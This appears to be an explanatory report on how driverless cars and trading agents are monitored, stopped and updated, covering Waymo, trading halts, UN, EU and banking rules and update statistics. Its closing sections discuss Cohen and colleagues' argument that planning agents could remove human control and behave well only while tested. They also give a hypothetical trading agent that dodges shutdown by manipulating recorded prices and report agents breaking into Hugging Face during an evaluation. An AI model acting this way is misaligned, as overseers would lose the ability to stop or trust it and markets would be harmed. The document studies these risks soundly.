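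A rule that a car must always stay where it stops would be dangerous in some places. Suppose a car stops in its lane on an unlit motorway, and a driver approaching at 108 km/h sees it from 80 metres away. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, their car travels 45 metres before it begins to brake. Braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 35 metres, it hits the stationary car at about 73 km/h. The right way to stop therefore depends on whether someone might be under or beside the car, how fast other traffic is moving and whether the car can still steer reliably. In July 2026, a UN group on automated driving agreed to do more work on cases where an automated car's stopping position may have contributed to a later collision.

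Staff can sometimes help the car remotely, either by giving it information while it continues to drive itself (remote assistance) or by controlling it directly (remote driving). An operator can also disable automated driving until someone allows it again. None of these can replace an automatic fallback, because the connection may fail and a person needs time to understand the scene.

The most drastic step is to withdraw the whole fleet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars hit and dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. The department also accused Cruise of withholding information about its cars' safety. In 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to federal regulators that omitted the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A regulator that relies on the company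 for its data may learn too late that it should stop a fleet, so it needs direct access to recordings of serious crashes.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, cameras on school buses recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars between August and late November.

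Waymo updated its software by 17 November and in December filed a recall covering 3,067 cars. For a software fault, a recall is mainly a legal record of the defect and its remedy, and the cars need not leave the road. The Austin school district reported further violations after the update. It had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, but the company declined. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, began an inquiry. The board's preliminary report describes a car that stopped and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

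The case shows how quickly monitoring can reveal whether an update worked, provided it tracks the right event. Nineteen violations in about three months is roughly 1.5 a week. If the update had changed nothing, there would have been only about a 5% chance of two weeks without a violation. By the same reasoning, a new violation soon after the update was a strong sign that the problem remained. Waymo could then have kept its cars away from bus routes at pick-up times until it had a better fix. This would have inconvenienced some passengers for a few hours a day, which matters much less than removing a risk to children. A company that can only withdraw its cars everywhere at once will hesitate much longer to act.

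### Warning signs before a crash

Crashes are too rare to give a timely warning, so monitors also track events that tend to come before them. Engineers call both kinds of measure safety performance indicators. Lagging indicators count outcomes such as injuries, while leading indicators count near misses and risky behaviour. Leading indicators can use distance headway, which is the gap to the car in front, or time to collision, which is that gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds.

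In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of such indicators to the UN group on automated driving, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The Commission used SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving by volunteers, with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. It scored each indicator by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen crash has a more alarming reading than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect indicator 1. Distance headway scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832. One possible reason for the difference is that a car following 5 metres behind another at the same high speed has no time to collision, because the gap isn't shrinking.

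These are good scores, but neither indicator is accurate enough to be the only basis for stopping a car. With an AUC of 0.88, a typical threshold would catch about 80% of crashes and also flag about 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 10,000 ends in a crash, the monitor would raise about 2,500 false alarms for every crash it caught.

The indicators are more useful for comparing whole fleets. Suppose the gap becomes dangerously short on 2.0% of trips with the old software and on 2.3% with the new. After 100,000 trips with each version, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance, although the same trips might include too few crashes to compare. The company could then withdraw the new version before anyone was hurt. This assumes that short gaps predict crashes by automated cars as well as they do for the human drivers in SHRP2, which may not be true. Neither indicator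 would have caught the school-bus violations, because a car can pass a stopped bus without coming close to anything, so a monitor also needs to count broken traffic rules.

### When stopping causes harm

If a market maker's agent behaves strangely, the firm protects itself by cancelling the agent's orders, but when several firms do this at once, a large sale can push the price down further. Suppose ten market makers are each willing to buy 1,000 shares at every one-cent step below the current price. An order to sell 20,000 shares then pushes the price down by two cents. If eight of the ten withdraw, the same order pushes it down by ten cents, which may breach the limits of the remaining two.

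Something like this happened in the United States on 6 May 2010. A joint report by staff of the CFTC and the SEC found that many automated trading systems paused after prices moved sharply, and that some market makers then widened their spreads or withdrew. With few genuine buyers left, some shares traded for a cent. In more than 20,000 trades, the price differed by at least 60% from its level a few minutes earlier. In the futures market where the fall began, the exchange's system paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

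The pause helped because it stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas market makers who withdraw one by one leave the sellers trading. But a badly designed halt can make a fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if share prices fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if they fell 7%. On 7 January prices fell 5% within minutes, and the fall reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed. Many observers blamed the small gap between the thresholds, which gave investors a reason to sell before the market closed. Regulators suspended the system that evening.

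A kill function can also leave a firm exposed. If an agent has bought shares and is about to sell futures to offset the risk, cancelling its orders leaves the firm holding the shares without the offset. The EU regulation therefore requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way of managing its remaining positions. If there is time, an agent can reduce the size of its orders before withdrawing. When orders are multiplying as they did at Knight, the firm should stop the agent at once and deal with the positions afterwards.

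Many cars stopping at once can also cause trouble. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked junctions. Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some had asked remote staff for confirmation, and the surge in requests caused delays. If 1,000 cars each needed 30 seconds of help once an hour, they would keep about eight people busy, but that would rise to 100 people if each car asked every five minutes. Waymo then gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively.

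## Learning after release and the rules on updates

Waymo responded to both the school-bus violations and the power cut by changing its cars' software. Such a change can fix one fault and introduce another, so somebody has to decide how much testing the new version needs. Engineers who retrain a policy periodically can decide this before each release, but a policy that learns live has already changed by the time anyone can test it.

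### Live learning and periodic retraining

The main attraction of live learning is speed. If a market changes abruptly, a trading agent that learns live can start adjusting within minutes. A frozen agent keeps using an outdated strategy until engineers have retrained and tested a replacement. If that takes ten trading days and the outdated strategy costs $5,000 a day, the delay costs the firm $50,000.

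The faster an agent learns, the more chance results affect it. An agent that averages its last 50 results reacts to a change about four times as fast as one that averages its last 200, but chance shifts its estimates twice as much. A rival can also deliberately mislead an agent that learns while in use, by letting a habit earn money for a while and then exploiting it. If engineers instead retrain the agent from stored records, they may notice the manipulation and remove the misleading data.

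Roads change more slowly than markets, and an agent can often adapt to them without learning. A frozen driving policy can take the road's grip as an input, and the car can update its estimate of that grip every second. Engineers can test the policy in advance at every level of grip from ice to dry asphalt, but they cannot test every set of weights that a neural network might reach through live learning.

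Whether cars learn separately or together also affects how much evidence there is about each policy. If 1,000 cars each drive 80,000 km a year, they produce 80 million km of evidence about a shared policy, or only 80,000 km about each policy if every car has learned its own. Shared live learning avoids this problem, but a wrong lesson from one street can then affect every car at once.

### Why an update weakens old evidence

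In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If automated cars had this same death rate, λ, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the cars are no worse, this chance must be at most 5%:

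e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = ln 20 / λ = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The required distance is about 275 million miles (443 million km). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. If one person died during that driving, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles (700 million km).

The calculation assumes a constant death rate, but an update can change that rate. Consider a fleet that drives 10 million miles a month and gets a new policy every month. After 28 months without a death, the company can be 95% confident that its 28 policies were, on average, no worse than human drivers. It has much less evidence about the policy now on the road. Even if that policy were three times as dangerous as a human driver, there would be a 72% chance of no deaths in its first month. Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 200 million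 miles by August 2026, but their software changed over those miles.

The company could detect a change sooner by counting more frequent events, such as police-reported crashes. At the human rate of one per 829,000 km, this fleet would have about 19 a month. The company would probably notice within a month if an update had doubled the rate, but not if it had raised it by a fifth. However, these crashes are a reliable guide to deaths only if the update doesn't change the ratio of deaths to crashes. For example, a policy that drives better in town but worse on motorways could have fewer crashes and still cause more deaths.

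### Which evidence carries over

Some of the old evidence remains useful because it concerns the car, the road or other drivers.

| Evidence gathered for the old version | Its value for the new version |
|---|---|
| Tests of brakes and sensors | Remains valid if the hardware is the same |
| Collection of dangerous situations | Remains valid as a test, but the new version has to take it |
| Proof that an action filter keeps a safe distance | Remains valid if the filter, its model and the car's perception are the same |
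| Comparisons of the simulator with real driving | Valid only for the kinds of situation they covered |
| Distance driven without a crash | Valid only where the new version would behave in the same way |

Engineers have to repeat the old tests even when they meant to change only one behaviour. A neural network uses many of the same weights in different situations, so training it to drive better in snow can make it worse at roundabouts. Researchers call severe cases "catastrophic forgetting". In June 2026, Canada asked a UN working group on AI in vehicles to add it to a list of risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

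Engineers can find out how much of the driving record still applies by replaying old journeys and counting how often the new version would have acted differently. The changed journeys need their own tests, however few they are, because human drivers cause only about one death in 18 million journeys, assuming an average journey of five miles. If the new version acted differently on one journey in 200, it would do so on about 90,000 of those 18 million, and a single additional fatal mistake among them would double the death rate.

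### Silent runs and staged release

A company can run a new version of its driving software in cars that the old version is driving. The new version receives the same sensor data and chooses actions, but the car does not carry them out. If the two versions choose different actions once every 1,000 km, a fleet that drives 16 million km a month will produce about 16,000 such cases a month. Engineers can replay all of them in a simulator and examine the worst ones by hand.

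In a silent run, the old version continues to drive, so the run shows where the new version would have acted differently but not what would have happened next. This is a bigger drawback in trading, where a silent order neither fills nor moves the price. A silent run can show that an agent would place strange or illegal orders, but not whether its legal orders would make money.

In a staged release, the new version takes over a small part of the fleet, and the company expands its use if the results are good. With 1% of the fleet, the new version would drive about 160,000 km in a month. A version three times as dangerous as a human driver would have a 56% chance of having no crashes that month. The company would catch only gross faults at this stage, unless it also counted near misses and broken traffic rules. With 10% of the fleet, a version as safe as a human driver would have about two crashes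 a month, and one three times as dangerous would have about six.

For this reason, each stage should last until the new version has driven a set distance, rather than for a set number of days. The company should also choose the cars at random, because a new version tested in quiet suburbs will look safer than an old one driven downtown.

### Limits on how far a policy may move

Another approach is to restrict how much an update can change. Suppose that in every situation the new policy departs from the old one with a probability of at most α. Over a drive of T steps, the chance that it does anything different is then at most

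1 − (1 − α)^T

With α = 1 in 100,000 and a ten-minute drive of 6,000 steps, this comes to 5.8%, so the chance of a crash on the drive can rise by at most 5.8 percentage points. That is a very weak guarantee. At 30 km/h, a human driver has a police-reported crash on only about one ten-minute drive in 166,000, so the limit would allow a crash rate nearly 10,000 times as high.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) introduced a training method that also limits how much each update can change a policy. The method was designed to make training more stable, but engineers cannot rely on such limits to show that a new policy is safe.

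Small changes can also add up. A hundred updates that each alter 1% of decisions could together alter all of them. Engineers should therefore compare each new version with the last one they fully tested, not with yesterday's. In trading, they can also limit behaviour directly, for example by letting a new version sell at most 10% faster or slower than the tested one.

### High-confidence policy improvement

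*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turns the decision to update into a statistical test. The user sets a minimum acceptable performance and the highest tolerable chance, δ, of accepting a policy that falls short of it. The algorithm splits the old policy's records in two, using one part to find a promising new policy and the other to estimate its performance by off-policy evaluation. It accepts the new policy only if a cautious estimate reaches the minimum. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays in use.

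One way to calculate the cautious estimate is

lower bound = X̄ − t × s / √n

where X̄ is the average of the reweighted results, s is their standard deviation, n is the number of records and t depends on δ. For δ = 5% and a large number of records, t is about 1.645.

For example, a bank's current policy saves clients 5.0 cents a share compared with selling everything at once, and the bank won't accept less. A new policy appears to save an average of 5.6 cents, with a standard deviation of 40 cents. With 10,000 records the lower bound is 5.6 − 1.645 × 0.4 = 4.94 cents, so the algorithm rejects the policy. If 40,000 records gave the same average, the bound would be 5.27 cents and the algorithm would accept it.

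The limit of 5% applies to a single update. If a firm tested 50 new policies that were all slightly worse than the minimum, the chance of accepting at least one could reach 92%. To keep the total risk at 5%, it would have to limit the risk to about 0.1% per update, which takes about 3.5 times as much data. A firm that updates often therefore needs stricter tests, although it has less time to collect data for each update.

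The guarantee also assumes that the future will resemble the records. This is reasonable when a website chooses which advertisement to show, one of the uses the researchers had in mind, but less so for a market whose traders adapt. For cars, the scarcity of serious crashes in the records remains a problem.

### Going back to the old version

If an update goes wrong, the company can reinstall the previous version, which engineers call a rollback. This is easy to plan with periodic releases, because there is a tested version to return to. With live learning, the company has to save copies of the policy as it changes and work out which was the last good one. If the agent learned the harmful behavior gradually over weeks, yesterday's copy may already have most of it.

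A rollback can itself cause harm if nobody has practised it, as when Knight Capital's engineers removed the new code from working servers. An old trading policy may also be unable to handle the positions the new one built up. The company should test the old version in the situation it would have to take over, and decide before the release which warning signs will trigger a rollback.

### What UN documents say about learning in the field

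In much of the world, a carmaker needs official approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. Many of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body. One of them, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates. A manufacturer must have an audited process for managing updates, and must check before each release whether the update affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the approval authority. The vehicle must also be able to return to its previous software or a safe state if an installation fails. This safeguard doesn't cover a driving policy that installs correctly but drives badly.

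According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working paper on AI in vehicle safety systems states that in regulated safety systems "learning does not occur as incremental training in the field". Retraining creates a new version, which the manufacturer must validate, verify and assess again and then release under Regulation No. 156.

GlobalAutoRegs lists the paper among others from the second half of 2026, without an author or an exact date. It closely matches a reference document that the forum's informal working group on AI has been drafting, so it probably comes from that group. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group planned to submit a formal version for the forum's session in June 2027. A paper from an informal group is not binding, and the sentence about learning describes current practice but does not forbid other approaches. The legal obstacle to live learning is Regulation No. 156, because a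 car that changed an approved function by itself would do so before any authority had assessed the change.

Regulators and industry had been moving towards this position for several years. FIA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a set of slides from the international federation of motoring clubs, proposed that vehicles should not be allowed to learn in operation. In September 2022 the forum's working party on automated vehicles held that new AI software relevant to a vehicle's type approval needs approval before deployment. OICA, the international association of carmakers, agreed, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

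The forum adopted a more formal text in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), it recommends that AI updates should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. Its drafters first called it a resolution, then a "guidance document", and Canada and the European Commission thought that even an endorsement was unnecessary. The text carries more weight than the working paper but isn't binding. The word "significantly" also allows small changes without a new certificate.

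### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026 the forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 treaty, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the members of the EU. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contains similar requirements for parties to a 1998 treaty, including the United States, Canada and China. Countries that voted for the technical regulation must begin the process of adopting it into their own law.

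The United Nations (2026) notified governments of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object. The date in the treaty notice doesn't match UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which reported that the new rules would take effect in about a month.

Under the rules, an automated car must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk. It must test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. After release, it must monitor and report on the cars' performance. In March 2026 a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict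 pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026).

A safety case is well suited to software that changes, because it links each claim to its evidence. A manufacturer that uses 5,000 simulated encounters to support its claim that its car stops for school buses has to run them again after retraining the software. Its claim about the strength of the brakes can stay as it is. But the manufacturer writes the safety case, so the authority has to notice if an update undermines a claim that the manufacturer left unchanged.

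American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so federal law did not require Waymo to get approval before changing how its cars behave around school buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration is updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and on improvements after deployment, but the guidance is voluntary.

### What the Netherlands and Japan proposed

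The forum is already working on amendments to both sets of rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, final drafts from this second phase are due by January 2029, and the topics include software parameter adaptation, system updates and AI that drives end to end.

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system to the working group on AI. Authorities would regulate how a manufacturer handles data, develops and validates models, controls changes and monitors cars in service. The proposal includes no AI tests for individual products, and manufacturers would not need new approval for each model update. In 2022, by contrast, the working party wanted approval before each relevant release.

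The proposal would let manufacturers correct dangerous faults sooner. But a sound process can still produce an inadequate update, as Waymo's first school-bus fix seems to have been. If authorities stop approving individual updates, they will need prompt access to the results of staged releases and the power to halt a release.

Japan's proposal, also from October, concerns end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Japan points out that it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. It proposes that regulators first identify the main issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

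Driving systems built as a single network make it harder to reuse old test results after an update. In a car with separate components, engineers can retrain the part that plans the route through traffic and keep their test results for the part that detects pedestrians. If one network does both, retraining it to change lanes more smoothly could make it worse at detecting pedestrians. An update that looks minor may then require almost as much testing as a new car.

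The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures that testing missed, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

### Updating a trading algorithm in the EU

Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires trading firms in the EU to test an algorithm before deploying it or making a substantial update. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release, but firms don't need a regulator's approval for each algorithm. The tests should ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways, follows the law and the exchange's rules, and keeps working in stressed markets. Firms must run them in an environment separate from live trading. The regulation also requires kill functions.

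Article 8 then requires a controlled deployment. Before the algorithm starts trading, the firm must set limits on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses. The firm can raise these limits as it gains evidence, much as a carmaker expands a staged release.

The regulation does not specify how large an update must be to count as substantial and require a new test. A firm could not use an agent that adjusts its policy every second if every adjustment counted. But if no adjustment counted, an agent that did not spoof at first could gradually learn to do so without ever being retested. A sensible firm would set limits on the agent's behaviour, such as how many of its large orders it cancels, and treat any change beyond those limits as a substantial update.

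Even a firm that only retrains its models may overlook an update. The AFM found that a firm may deny using machine learning in its trading because the model itself doesn't trade, even though the firm's algorithms rely on the model's price predictions. Such a firm could retrain the model every night and record no change to its trading algorithm, yet the algorithm would send different orders the next day. The model and the rules that act on its predictions should count as one system for testing.

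Supervisors have so far mostly urged vigilance. The AFM wants close monitoring of any move to reinforcement learning. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. ESMA advises considering all possible trading signals when setting limits, but this is hard to do for an agent that learns while trading, because its response to those signals keeps changing.

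### Model changes in banking

Banking has more precise rules on changing a model, at least for the models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against its loans. EU Delegated Regulation 529/2014 bases its thresholds on risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank needs its supervisor's permission for a change that lowers this total by 15% or more for the loans that the model covers, or by 1.5% or more for all of the bank's credit risk. Certain changes to a model's design also need permission whatever their effect on the total. For lesser changes, the bank only has to notify the supervisor.

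These thresholds apply only to reductions, because a bank gains when a model makes its loans look safer. Similar thresholds for a trading agent could apply to changes that might let the firm profit at others' expense, such as a rise in the share of orders it cancels.

With a numerical threshold, the starting point for the comparison also matters. If a model learned continuously and lowered the total by 1% a week, no single week's reduction would come close to 15%, but the cumulative reduction would pass it in week 17. The supervisor would notice this only by comparing the model with the approved version.

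### The EU AI Act

Two provisions of the EU's AI Act deal with systems that it classes as high-risk and that keep learning after release. Article 15(4) requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. For example, a lender that wrongly rejects everyone from one district never finds out who would have repaid. If its scoring system learns only from approved loans, the new data won't correct the mistake.

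Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, changes do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. For example, a developer of credit-scoring software might specify that the system may adjust its weights monthly, as long as no weight moves more than 5% from its original value and the error rate stays below 8% in every age group. The system could then learn within these limits without another assessment.

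The Act therefore permits live learning within limits set in advance, but it does not say how wide the limits may be. For credit scoring, the developer normally carries out the assessment itself, so no outside body has to check the limits before release. A developer could set limits so wide that almost any change would fall within them.

The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but not those that assess companies or are used to detect fraud. Both provisions will apply to consumer credit scoring once the high-risk requirements take effect.

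Cars are subject to EU vehicle law instead, including the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles. When the Commission writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components, it must take into account some of the AI Act's requirements, including Article 15 but not Article 43. Carmakers therefore have no exception for changes planned in advance unless vehicle law introduces one.

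Trading algorithms are not on the high-risk list, so neither provision applies to them. How far a trading agent may learn after release depends mainly on Delegated Regulation 2017/589 and on what its owner and the supervisor consider a substantial update.

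## The arguments for and against strict limits on learning

Current rules largely leave firms to decide how far an agent may learn after release. A stricter policy would forbid some kinds of learning outright. The case for it has five premises:

1. Nobody can write down the intended goal in full.
2. The harder an agent optimises the written goal, the more it exploits whatever the goal leaves out.
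3. Tests cannot cover the rare cases in which the worst harm occurs.
4. Further learning weakens the evidence from tests the agent has already passed.
5. The harm can be large, and it falls mainly on people who never agreed to the risk.

Someone can accept some of these and reject others, and most of them hold to a different degree for driving and for trading.

### Incomplete goals

Designers leave things out of both driving and trading objectives, but a gap in a trading objective is more likely to lead the agent to harm people as a means to its goal, because trading profits often come from somebody else's loss. When a spoofer sells at a price it has pushed up, for example, its extra profit comes from the buyers who overpay. A driving agent seldom gains anything by hurting people. If its reward ignores noise, it may wake residents by taking a faster route, but waking them is a side effect.

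On the other hand, a trading firm can give its agent a much smaller task. An agent that has to sell 1,000 shares by noon, and can only place sell orders, can't create false demand with buy orders, even if its objective is incomplete. A car on a public road can't have such a small task, because almost anything can happen on an ordinary journey.

### Stronger optimisation

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, performance sometimes collapsed suddenly as networks grew. A small calculation suggests why. Suppose training compares n policies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Among ordinary policies, a higher reward means better behaviour. But one policy in 1,000 uses a loophole that earns far more reward than any ordinary policy and does serious harm. The chance that the search finds at least one such policy is

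1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is 1% for 10 policies, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. More search improves behaviour up to a point, and then it nearly always ends in the loophole.

More optimisation does harm only when the agent's permitted actions include a harmful way to score well. Without such a loophole, it helps. GIGAFLOW's agents, for example, learned to merge reliably only after 100 billion training steps. In trading, researchers have already identified spoofing as a loophole and can calculate when it is profitable. The known loopholes in driving come mostly from crude rewards in simulators, and many of them, such as parking on a ramp, are easy to see. Heavy training on profit alone is therefore more suspect than heavy training on a driving reward that engineers have checked.

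### Rare cases, old tests and other people

A large fleet of self-driving cars can drive far enough to measure how often it injures people, but not yet how often it kills them. Trading firms have even less data on financial crises. If one comes every ten years, 30 years of records contain only three, each with its own causes. But a firm can limit its loss without predicting the cause. An agent that may own at most $2 million of shares, and may not borrow or sell short, can't lose more than $2 million in a market crash. A car's potential harm can't be capped this way, because a car can kill someone even at low speed.

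The premise that old tests become outdated applies to monthly retraining as much as to live learning, so it supports retesting before each release, not a ban on further learning. In trading, it is also partly an argument against freezing a policy, because rivals keep changing and the market may now differ from the one in which the policy was tested.

A driverless car can harm third parties on every journey, but in trading that risk depends on scale. A small fund that loses its investors' money mostly hurts people who accepted the risk, whereas a large market maker, or fifty funds with similar agents, can hurt everyone who trades. The argument for strict limits therefore applies to all driverless cars but only some trading agents.

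### Five limits of increasing strength

| Limit | What it still allows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| No live learning | Retraining, with tests before each release | Learning weakens old tests; others bear the harm |
| No exploration outside simulation | Live use of tested policies, and learning from the records | Tests miss rare cases; others bear the harm |
| A narrow set of actions and conditions | Learned control within them | Goals are incomplete; optimisation exploits the gaps; tests miss rare cases; others bear the harm |
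| No planning over long horizons | Learned reactions to the immediate situation | Goals are incomplete; optimisation exploits the gaps; others bear the harm; and planning agents can get round safeguards |
| No learned control at all | Learned predictions that feed hand-written rules | All five premises, and that the alternative is safer |

A ban on live learning requires few assumptions, but it is hard to define. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes agents in which a slow component plans how to do a task, and developers then retrain a faster component to do it without planning. Training and use are hard to tell apart in such an agent. A trading agent built on a language model can change its behaviour even without retraining. It could keep notes on which trades made money and read them every morning, so the ban would have to cover the notes as well.

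The reason for limiting exploration applies even when an agent's goal is perfect, because the agent must try actions whose results it doesn't know, and those that turn out badly may harm other people. The limit can still allow a firm to choose at random between options it has already tested.

Limiting an agent's permitted actions and operating conditions also helps contain the faults of a frozen policy, because the agent can't use a loophole that requires a forbidden action. These limits make testing easier too. A car that must handle ten kinds of weather, five kinds of road and four speed ranges has 200 combinations to test. With two of each, there are only eight, so engineers can test each combination 25 times as much for the same effort.

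The harm from banning learned control would differ greatly between the two fields. Most of the Dutch trading firms that the AFM surveyed already came close to meeting this limit, because hand-written rules placed their orders. For cars, the effect depends on what replaces the learned driver. If people drive instead, the ban may lead to more deaths. If engineers write the planner by hand, the harm is less clear, since such planners scored slightly better than *CaRL*'s learned agent in simulation.

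### Agents that plan far ahead

The argument for restricting long-horizon planning comes mainly from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science*. Its five authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI.

Cohen and colleagues are concerned with long-term planning agents, which look for the plan that best serves a goal over a long period. Suppose people reward such an agent when it does well and withhold the reward when it doesn't. The agent could secure the reward permanently by removing their control over it, so a capable enough agent has an incentive to do that if it gets the chance. Agents with other long-term goals have a similar incentive, because anyone who can switch an agent off can stop it from reaching almost any goal. An agent that can plan this well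 may also recognise a test and behave well until it is over, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. They want governments to ban the development of sufficiently capable agents of this kind, to control the resources needed to build them and to make reporting mandatory.

An agent that recognises tests poses a harder problem than one that fails rarely. If a car makes a fatal mistake once in 100 million miles, nobody has driven it far enough to find out, but more driving would eventually reveal the mistake. More tests of the same kind don't help when an agent behaves well because it has recognised the test.

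Their argument applies in full only to an agent that gives weight to the distant future, knows enough about its supervisors to plan around them, and can take actions that affect them. A driving policy like GIGAFLOW's lacks the knowledge and the actions, since its inputs describe the nearby road and its outputs only move the car. Its horizon is probably short as well. With ten decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.999, a reward one minute away counts for 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 55%, of an immediate one, and a reward one hour away counts for less than a trillionth. Controls on resources would not affect such agents either, because GIGAFLOW's entire training run cost less than $8,000.

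An agent that manages a fund comes closer. If it makes one decision a day with the same discount factor, a reward 250 trading days away still counts for 78% as much as an immediate one. If it can only place orders, it can't deceive its supervisors in conversation, but it could learn to avoid being stopped without understanding what stopping is. Suppose the firm shuts the agent down once its recorded loss passes $1 million, and that training episodes ended at the same point. Because the agent earned no reward after a shutdown, it learned to keep the recorded loss below the limit. It can do this by trading carefully, or by buying a few thinly traded shares just before the close to raise their recorded price.

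Planning also matters in trading over much shorter periods. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulations, agents with a planning component learned to create price bubbles together. Goldstein considers this an even stronger reason than collusion to change how regulators approach such agents, because bubbles threaten market stability. But these schemes may last only a few trades, so a ban on agents that plan years ahead would miss them. A regulator would have to target the manipulation itself.

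Cohen and colleagues' argument applies most directly to a general-purpose agent put in charge of money. An agent that can write programs, send messages and open accounts can affect the people who supervise it, whatever job its owner has given it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* calls the argument compelling and proposes regulating agents according to how autonomously they operate. That test would distinguish a general-purpose agent from one that can only sell a client's shares before noon.

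AI laboratories restricted some reinforcement learning of general-purpose agents in 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

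Those agents could use computers and networks, so the pauses are no evidence that a driving policy in a closed simulator is dangerous. The pauses do show that developers can halt this kind of training when they are worried. The break-in is more relevant to narrower agents, because it shows that a test environment is safe only if the agent can't act outside it. A trading agent that trains on a computer with a live connection to an exchange doesn't meet that condition.

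### The crash record of a learned driver

If a learned driver is safer than human drivers, a limit that keeps it off the road does harm. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* reports that 36,640 people died on American roads in a single recent year. Jonathan Adkins, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in the association's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting deaths caused by human drivers.

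Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison supports this objection. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, studied 56.7 million driverless miles (91 million km) up to January 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes with human drivers' police-reported crashes, matched by location, road type and vehicle type. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured anyone, set off an airbag or caused a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer of these collisions with injuries (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

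The company has since updated the figures in Waymo's *Safety Impact*, using the same methods, to cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

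The last row comes from about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

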